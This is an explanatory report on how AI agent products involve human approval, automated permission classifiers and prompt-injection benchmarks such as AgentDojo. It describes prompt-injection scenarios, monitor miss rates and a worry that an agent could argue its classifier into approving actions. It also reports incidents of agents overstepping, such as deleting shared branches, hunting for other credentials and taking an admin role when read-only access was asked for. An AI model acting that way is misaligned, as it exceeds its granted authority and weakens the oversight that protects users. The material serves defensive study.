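Meta's Rule of Two calls for human approval, or another reliable check, when an agent needs untrusted content, private data and outside communication in the same session. But each request interrupts someone, and Anthropic argued in its submission to NIST that a person who has to approve every action might as well do the task themselves. Product teams therefore have to choose which decisions need human approval and when in the task to request it.

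### Forms of human control

A person can control an agent before it starts a task, while it works or after it finishes. The table shows how each form of control could apply to the Bob task.

| Form of control | When it acts | Example in the Bob task |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions | Before the task | The user always lets the agent read email but requires approval before it sends any |
| Approval of a plan | Before the agent changes anything | The user approves the steps "find Bob's email, identify the report, send it to Bob" |
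| Approval of a single action | Just before the action | The user sees the recipient and the attachment, then allows or refuses the email |
| A question from the agent | When the agent is unsure | The agent asks which of two sales reports Bob means |
| Supervision | While the agent works | The user sees the agent open the salary file and stops it |
| Handing back control | At a step the user should do personally | The user types the password for the mail account |
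| Review afterwards | After the task | The user checks the sent messages and finds a second email |

Supervision only helps if the user is watching at the right moment. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), Claude Code shows a to-do list that users can follow and change, and they can stop the agent at any time. OpenAI makes the agent in its Atlas browser pause on certain riskier sites, such as those of banks, until it has confirmed that the user is watching.

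Reviewing an action afterwards is too late to keep the salary file inside the company, but it suits work that the user can undo. At Adobe, for example, agents build and check product pages, and engineers receive the finished code changes for review. Claude Code has an "accept edits" mode for users who prefer to review changes at the end. In this mode, the agent can also delete files in its working folder without asking, so the user may need a saved copy to recover them.

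### Standing permissions and permission modes

In Claude's apps, users can set each action a tool offers to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read their calendar but wants to approve any invitation it sends. These settings save the user from repeating the same decision, but they apply to a whole type of action, so "always allow" for sending email would cover messages to any recipient, including outside addresses.

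Claude Code adds permission modes, which determine what happens to actions that have no specific rule. Anthropic's documentation describes these four, among others:

- **Manual:** Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- **Auto:** a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.
- **Don't ask:** Claude Code refuses anything that would need an approval prompt. This suits scheduled jobs, where nobody is present to answer.
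- **Bypass permissions:** nearly everything runs without a prompt or a safety check.

A rule that blocks an action applies in all of these modes, even the last. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it". In auto mode, the classifier will then block deployments, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time. If Claude Code condenses a long conversation, the instruction may disappear. Anthropic therefore recommends a blocking rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

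### How Plan Mode works

A task with dozens of actions can produce dozens of approval prompts, and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code so that users could judge the overall approach instead. It works as follows:

1. Claude reads files and runs commands to explore the project, but Claude Code blocks changes to the source files.
2. Claude asks any questions it has and presents a plan.
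3. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes or approve it.
4. When approving the plan, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let auto mode check the work.

Claude Code doesn't apply the block on edits in terminal sessions where the user has made the bypass mode available.

After the user approves a plan, the session switches to the chosen permission mode, and that mode, rather than the plan, determines which actions need a further check. CaMeL is more restrictive because its interpreter can run only what the planner's program contains. An older version of the side panel in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, is closer to CaMeL. Its plan lists the websites Claude intends to use, and Claude has to ask before it uses any others.

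Whether a plan can expose an attack also depends on when the agent reads the malicious text. If the agent reads Bob's email while planning, the request for the salary file may appear in the plan, where the user could notice the unfamiliar address. If it reads the email only after the user approves the plan, the approved plan will show no sign of the attack. Anthropic adds that plan review works only if plans are short enough to read, which will become harder as agents take on longer tasks.

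### Questions that the agent raises

Approval prompts usually follow fixed rules, but an agent can also stop because it is unsure what the user wants. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by placing it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. In a study of real use, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

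These figures suggest that Claude recognises some difficult tasks. They don't show whether it asked the right questions, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. Product settings such as auto mode can also encourage Claude to continue without stopping for clarification.

Having the agent ask the user questions is a weak defence against prompt injection because a successful attack may leave the agent with no doubts. If the email to Bob's correspondent convinces the model that the user wants the salary file sent, the model has no reason to ask. Questions are more useful when the user's own instruction is ambiguous, as in Anthropic's example of the misread instruction to delete emails.

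### Criteria for asking

Six considerations help teams decide whether an action needs a check:

- whether anyone can undo it;
- how large the loss could be;
- whether it sends data outside the user's accounts;
- whether it affects other people;
- whether untrusted content influenced it;
- how clearly the user asked for it.

Claude Code's auto mode turns such criteria into detailed rules. Its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The table matches some of auto mode's default rules to the six criteria.

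| Criterion | Auto mode normally allows | Auto mode normally blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Editing files in the working folder | Permanently destroying files that existed before the session |
| Size of loss | Deleting the exact jobs that Claude created in the session | Mass deletion in cloud storage |
| Data leaving | Sending data to services the user has listed as trusted | Sending sensitive data to an outside service |
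| Other people | Changes limited to the user's own project | Changes to a shared computing cluster that could affect other users' jobs |
| Untrusted content | Reading a web page for information | An action that seems to result from hostile content |
| Clarity of the request | Overwriting the history of a code branch that the user named | The same action when the user only said "you can force-push" |

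The last row refers to a force push, which replaces the shared history of a code project and can erase colleagues' work. To approve one, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, here the branch. The approval normally covers one action, so Claude can't treat it as permission to repeat it later.

Several criteria depend on facts that the model may not have. For example, deleting a database that customers rely on is far more serious than deleting a test copy. Software can supply some of these facts automatically. Before running a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. Tool developers can also use MCP to label an action as destructive. Anthropic told NIST that none of these methods is fully reliable on its own.

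The criteria can also conflict. Sending Bob the sales report is irreversible, and his email influenced the choice of file, but the user clearly asked the agent to send him a report. An approval prompt could still be worthwhile because the user never said which report. To be useful, the prompt would have to show the file name and Bob's address, not just ask whether the agent may send an email.

### An illustrative decision rule

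A simple rule can show how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Ask the user when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, and L is the loss if it goes ahead. If the user is asked to approve the action, d is the chance that they notice the problem, and c is the loss from interrupting them. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. A prompt prevents this loss only when the user notices the problem, so its expected benefit is p × L × d.

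Suppose an agent is about to make a payment, with p = 0.001, L = $2,000 and c = $0.50. The next table compares an attentive user with one who approves most prompts without reading them.

| | d = 0.8 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a prompt | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Loss the prompt prevents (p × L × d) | $1.60 | $0.20 |
| Loss that remains with a prompt | $0.40 | $1.80 |
| Remaining loss plus the cost of asking | $0.90 | $2.30 |

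The agent should ask the attentive user, since $1.60 is more than $0.50, but not the inattentive user, because asking would cost more than it saves. The break-even point is d = 0.25, so a prompt is worthwhile here only if the user would notice more than a quarter of unwanted payments.

When d is low, the team needs another control, because the expected loss is still $2.00 if the agent simply goes ahead. A $200 limit on the payment tool, for example, would reduce the expected loss to $0.20 without anyone having to read an approval prompt.

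Untrusted content raises p. If the agent has just read a stranger's email and p rises to 0.01, the approval prompt's expected benefit is $2.00 even with d = 0.1, so under the rule the agent should ask. But an attacker can also make the payment look routine, which lowers d, so the team can't safely treat p and d as independent.

The rule leaves out several things that matter:

- **Harm to other people.** If the salary file leaks, the employees in it suffer most of the harm, and they never agreed to the risk. A team could include their losses in L, but there is no obvious price for a loss of privacy that nobody can reverse.
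- **Rare disasters.** A one-in-100-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of only $0.10. The rule would never ask about it, even though one such loss could destroy a small company.
- **Authority.** The agent that renews a subscription to keep its own work going may cost the company very little, but someone with the authority to make contracts still has to agree.
- **The effect on later prompts.** Each extra prompt may make the user less attentive to the next, so c should include more than a few seconds of lost time.

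For these reasons, a company may set fixed rules for some actions, whatever their expected loss.

### Which actions products put to the user

Anthropic and OpenAI both use fixed rules in their browser agents, but the rules differ. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's rules on emails and bank transfers are from the agent's launch, as reported in ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*.

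| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and payments | Never allowed | Asks before high-impact actions and refuses bank transfers |
| Messages | Asks in manual mode; an automatic check reviews them in auto mode | The user has to supervise the sending of an email |
| Logins and sensitive details | Asks before granting an authorisation or entering potentially sensitive information; never creates accounts | The user can take over the browser to enter sensitive information |
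| Deletions | Never deletes anything permanently | Asks before high-impact actions |
| Downloads | Asks first, and never downloads from untrusted sources | Not possible in the Atlas browser |

ChatGPT agent may no longer be available. Spur, a company that sells AI for customer service, says OpenAI replaced it with ChatGPT Work, which launched in July 2026. The right-hand column is therefore best read as an example of how OpenAI has decided which actions need human approval.

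Anthropic's outright bans avoid relying on the user's attention, but they also rule out useful work, such as ordering groceries. Its list of prohibited actions includes completing instructions from emails or web content. Taken literally, this ban would stop Claude from sending Bob the report he asked for. The guide is also unclear about the "skip all approvals" mode. It describes Claude as not pausing to ask in this mode, but elsewhere lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

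Google's Gemini agent in Chrome can return control to the user if its critic keeps rejecting its actions. Google's and Microsoft's coding agents rely on broader rules than the browser agents in the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini CLI, in its restricted mode, asks for approval before every action. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot lets its agent work freely inside a sandbox and asks for approval only when an action would go beyond it.

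### How 21 production systems involve people

Wang, Li and Tian, who also worked on the AgentPI benchmark, included these two coding agents in a survey of 21 production systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They concluded that all 21 systems keep people involved in security, while much academic research tries to do without human involvement.

The team relied on public material about the systems, such as documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Two researchers separately classified a random 20% of the papers and systems, then agreed on five categories. One of them classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results.

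| Category | What the user does | Production systems | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses actions as the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing extra; the system checks actions against the user's request | 0 | 5 |

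The figure of 14 for policy specification includes some products more than once. The detailed list has three entries for Claude Code and two for the coding tool Cursor, so it covers 11 different products.

The finding about all 21 systems also depends on a broad definition of human involvement, which includes setting up a sandbox once, before any work begins. Some of the products let users turn off approval prompts altogether. So the survey doesn't show that a person approves every risky action in these systems.

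Wang and colleagues argue that people should stay involved, partly because users' requests leave out information that even a perfect model couldn't recover, such as how much risk they would accept. They cite research on coding agents in which asking the user for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. They also warn that an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool a second model that checks it. A direct rule, such as "only read files in this folder", avoids both problems because software can enforce it without guessing what the user meant.

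They also treat the companies' choices as evidence that human involvement works better than the alternatives. This is the weakest part of the argument, because companies might use approval prompts even if the prompts worked badly. They are easy to build and let a company pass responsibility to its users. Readers can't tell from public documentation why companies use them.

Wang and colleagues criticise how these systems involve people. Users often have to choose between constant interruptions and permissions that keep growing, because each click on "always allow" lets the agent do more and few products help users reverse it. Ordinary users also tend to get the least reliable rules, because they write them in plain language that the agent's own model has to interpret, while programmers and administrators can write rules that software enforces.

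The researchers favour risk-based approval, in which routine actions run automatically and dangerous ones need a person's consent. RTBAS, a research system that works this way, stopped all targeted attacks in its developers' tests and lost only 2% of utility. None of the 21 systems had adopted it.

### The case for automated checks

The figure of zero for intent anchoring was already questionable in April 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had announced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March. Auto mode uses a classifier to block actions that go beyond the user's request, which closely resembles intent anchoring. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. By then, OpenAI's Codex also had an automatic review mode.

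The argument for this change is that people are poor at checking long series of technical requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users stop paying close attention after many prompts, and some turn off all the checks. In an Anthropic experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. An automated check also lets an agent work for hours without waiting for someone to answer.

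Auto mode handles a proposed action in this order:

1. Claude Code applies any rule that the user or administrator has set for the action.
2. If no rule applies, it usually allows actions that only read information and edits in the working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.
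5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, it removes tool results from the classifier's input. This partly addresses the objection that an attacker could fool the checking model too. Like other classifiers that never receive untrusted text, this one is harder to manipulate but has less information about the task.

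The checks can still fail. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12% in the first test. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so these rates don't estimate how often the classifier fails in normal use.

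Automated checks can also catch mistakes when there is no attacker. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and the classifier flagged the mismatch.

Although Anthropic sells the product it is defending, it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users of auto mode can also require their own approval for particular commands. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The case for automation is strong for routine actions, where the question is whether a command is dangerous and a tired person may miss the danger. It is weaker when the decision depends on something only the user knows, such as whether Bob's accountant is allowed to see the sales report.

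### Overseeing agents that delegate to other agents

Delegation makes human and automated oversight harder. An agent can give parts of its task to other agents, called subagents, which often work at the same time. Anthropic points out that the user then no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow.

An approval prompt can also lose context when agents delegate work. Suppose the main agent asks one subagent to read Bob's email and another to collect the files. The main agent then asks the second subagent for the salary file, and that subagent asks the user for access. Because it has never seen the email, it can't tell the user that the request began with a line written by an outsider. Provenance labels could preserve this information, but only if every agent passed them on.

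In auto mode, Claude Code uses a classifier to check a subagent's work at three points. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, applies the usual checks to each action, and reviews the finished work before the main agent reads the subagent's report. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. This check therefore relies on the main agent's model responding appropriately to the warning.

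According to Anthropic's developer documentation, subagents inherit the main agent's permission mode if it is auto, accept edits or bypass permissions. A user who turns off the checks for the main agent therefore also turns them off for its subagents. By default, though, auto mode blocks Claude from launching another autonomous agent that would run without human approval or a sandbox.

These controls work because one company runs all the agents involved. Anthropic's submission to NIST describes a harder case, in which agents call services that other organisations run. If agent A gives a task to agent B, it is unclear which of A's permissions B should inherit, or whether B should pass on A's credentials if it then calls agent C. Anthropic says companies in regulated industries are already asking these questions, but that the right answer will vary between systems. It advised NIST against prescribing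 particular designs so early.

A cautious approach would give each agent only the permissions its part of the task needs. Whenever an agent asked for approval, the user would see the original task request and every agent involved. This would help the user understand what they were approving. But the approval requests would be longer, and there would probably be more of them, because agents with narrow permissions would have to ask for more access whenever their part of the task changed.

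## How well human approval works in practice

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user refuses bad requests. Some researchers study whether users do so by examining records of agent use. Others plant a mistake or a dangerous request in an experiment and count how many people catch it. The records cover far more people, but they rarely show which requests a careful person would have refused.

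### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The rest come from software that other companies have built on Claude, where Anthropic can only examine tool calls one at a time. It sampled 998,481 of these calls. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the conversations, so Claude classified them, for example by how complex the task was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

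People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

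Claude asked clarifying questions on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, and it also paused by itself for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

### Whether oversight has moved or weakened

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users oversee Claude as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can supervise an agent well without approving everything it does.

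The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it looks. A user who approves each action can object by rejecting an approval prompt. Without those prompts, the main way to object is to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

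The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of steps. That may be fine when the work is going well, but an interruption has to come in time to prevent a mistake, and an agent could send someone the wrong file within seconds.

The data from other companies' software fits either interpretation. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. It also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so both percentages are upper limits. The stakes were usually low, since only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

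Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the trend in Claude Code. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the product's default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action. Software is unusually easy to test before release, so people in other fields may not be able to supervise agents in the same way.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

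Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. They may have known about more incidents because they used agents more heavily, and the survey can't show which came first. Wu and colleagues also relied on self-reported habits and did not aim for a representative sample.

These studies show that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Neither measured how many harmful actions users stopped or missed, so it is unclear whether experienced users catch as many problems as they did when they were new.

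### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic calls this "consent fatigue" and warns that it becomes a risk when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Approval becomes a habit, and the prompts stop working as a check.

Writers on the subject often cite the statistic that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. The figure comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's engineering post about auto mode. The post doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period covered, or separate rates for harmless and risky actions. In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%, without explaining the difference.

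A high approval rate can mean that people aren't reading the prompts, or that most requests are acceptable. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts and refuse 30. The first user's agent made 30 bad requests, and the user caught them all. The second user's agent made 200 bad requests, and the user missed 170. Both users have an approval rate of 97%. To distinguish between these cases, Anthropic would need to report what share of the bad requests people refused.

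The rate also leaves out actions that never produced an approval prompt. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents in Plan Mode, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic sees this gap as a further sign of inattention. The rejections show that people don't approve everything, but a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully they read.

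In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because they are under pressure to deliver. It argues that products shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

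Approval can fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and identified user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even an alert user can't make an informed decision about a one-line command that starts a long script.

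### Experiments with planted dangers and mistakes

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on code in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The published counts imply this breakdown:

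| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate of 13.6% is below the 25% needed to make a prompt worthwhile in the invented payment example. The table also shows that testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which suggests that asking a person to check whatever the classifier allows would add little for commands like these.

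Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have understood it, and others may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. The study shows that people can miss obvious dangers, but the 13.6% rate may not apply to developers protecting their own work.

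*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is an independent laboratory study of mistakes in an agent's finished work. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

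Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but their efforts often couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

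Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that frequent users get better at knowing when to step in.

Participants also did better after learning that they had missed something. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. An obvious failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people.

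Success also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Neither experiment involved a real prompt injection. A planted request that looks like part of the job may be harder to notice than a dangerous command. For example, a user who expects to send Bob a report may not look closely at a second attachment.

### How auto mode decides

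Claude Code's auto mode hands most routine decisions from the user to a classifier. Other companies have followed the same reasoning. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak justify an automatic reviewer in the coding tool Cursor by arguing that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool results, and it also removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't argue the classifier into approving something. In Anthropic's tests, leaving both in made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

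With this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel a particular one, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to Claude's input if it finds any.

The classifier has more than 20 default rules on what to block. They cover losing or leaking data, weakening security settings, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing reviews that protect other people's work. In one example from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude tried to delete branches on a shared server. In another, Claude hit a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use.

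The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
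| 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. A false alarm usually does little harm, because Claude can try another way and the user has to step in only after repeated blocks. If no one is there to answer, Claude Code ends the task.

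Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real behaviour. But the rate is based on only 52 actions, so even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

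In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Clearer danger signs would not solve this problem, because the hard part is working out what the user meant.

### Evidence from use and from outside Anthropic

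Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or habits. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary use.

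Outside researchers have found the system hard to test because Anthropic hasn't released the classifier separately. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, had to measure it inside Claude Code. Auto mode allowed every call the study tried when the instruction came in the user's own message. The classifier treats such messages as evidence of what the user wants, so it offers little protection to someone who has been tricked into pasting in a harmful request.

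*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority. The test's requests were deliberately ambiguous, which fits Anthropic's finding about consent.

Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams. But the published comparison with human reviewers covers only Claude Code, and an error rate for shell commands is weak evidence of how well a classifier can judge an email to a customer.

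### Clearer prompts and sandboxes as alternatives

Designers could instead keep the user in charge and improve the approval prompts. A prompt protects the user only if it describes the action accurately. It should also describe the effect in terms the user can judge, such as "delete 212 files, which you can't recover". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is recoverable.

*Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that offers narrower permissions. When participants clicked "always allow" in an ordinary interface, they gave the agent unrestricted use of that tool, whereas the same click in ConLeash only let later requests within a specific boundary run without another prompt. This limits the damage from a careless click. The study had only 16 participants, and narrower permissions don't by themselves show that people notice bad requests.

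Claude Code's sandbox greatly reduces the number of approval prompts and blocks actions outside its boundaries even when the user isn't paying attention. Anthropic considers it safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. The sandbox also doesn't prevent harmful actions within its boundaries. For example, an agent allowed to send email could send Bob the salary file instead of the sales report.

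These measures work better together than separately. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment. A sandbox can limit the damage when the classifier is wrong, and the classifier can catch some unwanted actions that the sandbox permits. People may also pay more attention to approval prompts when fewer of them are routine, although none of these studies has tested that directly.

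Developers seem to want a similar combination. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Many developers also found supervision mentally demanding, even though most said agents had reduced their workload.

### Where human approval is most useful

The evidence is strongest against using long series of technical approval prompts as the main safeguard. Developers would do better to block clearly forbidden actions with software and let a classifier handle routine ones, provided the agent's access is limited enough that some misses by the classifier are tolerable.

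People are still more useful for decisions that depend on something only they know, such as whether a plan suits them. Users reject a high proportion of plans, which suggests that they exercise judgement when reviewing them, but they might not recognise an attack.

There is also a case for human review of rare, high-stakes actions, which Anthropic itself recommends. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect (an average of 10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Longer review may not have caused the better results, but a company that relies on human approval should at least give reviewers enough time and choose people with the expertise to test the agent's work.

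Most of the figures on approval rates, detection and classifier errors come from Anthropic, which sells the product they support. The independent studies have broadly similar findings, but they rely on small samples or self-reports. In a stronger test, outside researchers would insert realistic prompt injections into people's normal work and compare the people's decisions with those of several companies' classifiers.

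## How resistance to prompt injection is measured

Different tests of the same model can give very different attack success rates. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence in place, a static attack succeeded in 30% of their AgentDojo scenarios and an adaptive search succeeded in all of them. In a public competition in late 2025, people succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts against the same model. These results are compatible because the attacks differed, and because the first two rates are per scenario while the competition's is per attempt.

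### How AgentDojo builds a test case

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes what has become the most widely used public benchmark for prompt injection against agents. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment holds invented data, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, which the agent can read and change through simulated tools.

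Every environment has user tasks and injection tasks. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a particular file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs each user task with each injection task in the same environment, which gave the first version 629 test cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
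|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A test case from the banking environment runs like this:

1. AgentDojo inserts the attack into data that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the text of the bill.
2. The agent receives the user's request and the list of tools, and works until it finishes.
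3. A short program inspects the bank's data after the run and determines whether the agent paid the bill.
4. Another program determines whether the agent sent money to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary programs for scoring because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as a judge. The programs return the same result every time, but someone has to write them by hand for each task.

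An attack can fail because the agent is unable to carry it out, rather than because the agent resists it. One injection task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often completed only one of the two steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also give the agent an injection task as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent fails even then, a low attack success rate on that task may reflect a lack of ability.

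### The three numbers AgentDojo reports

AgentDojo reports three numbers for each agent:

- **Utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

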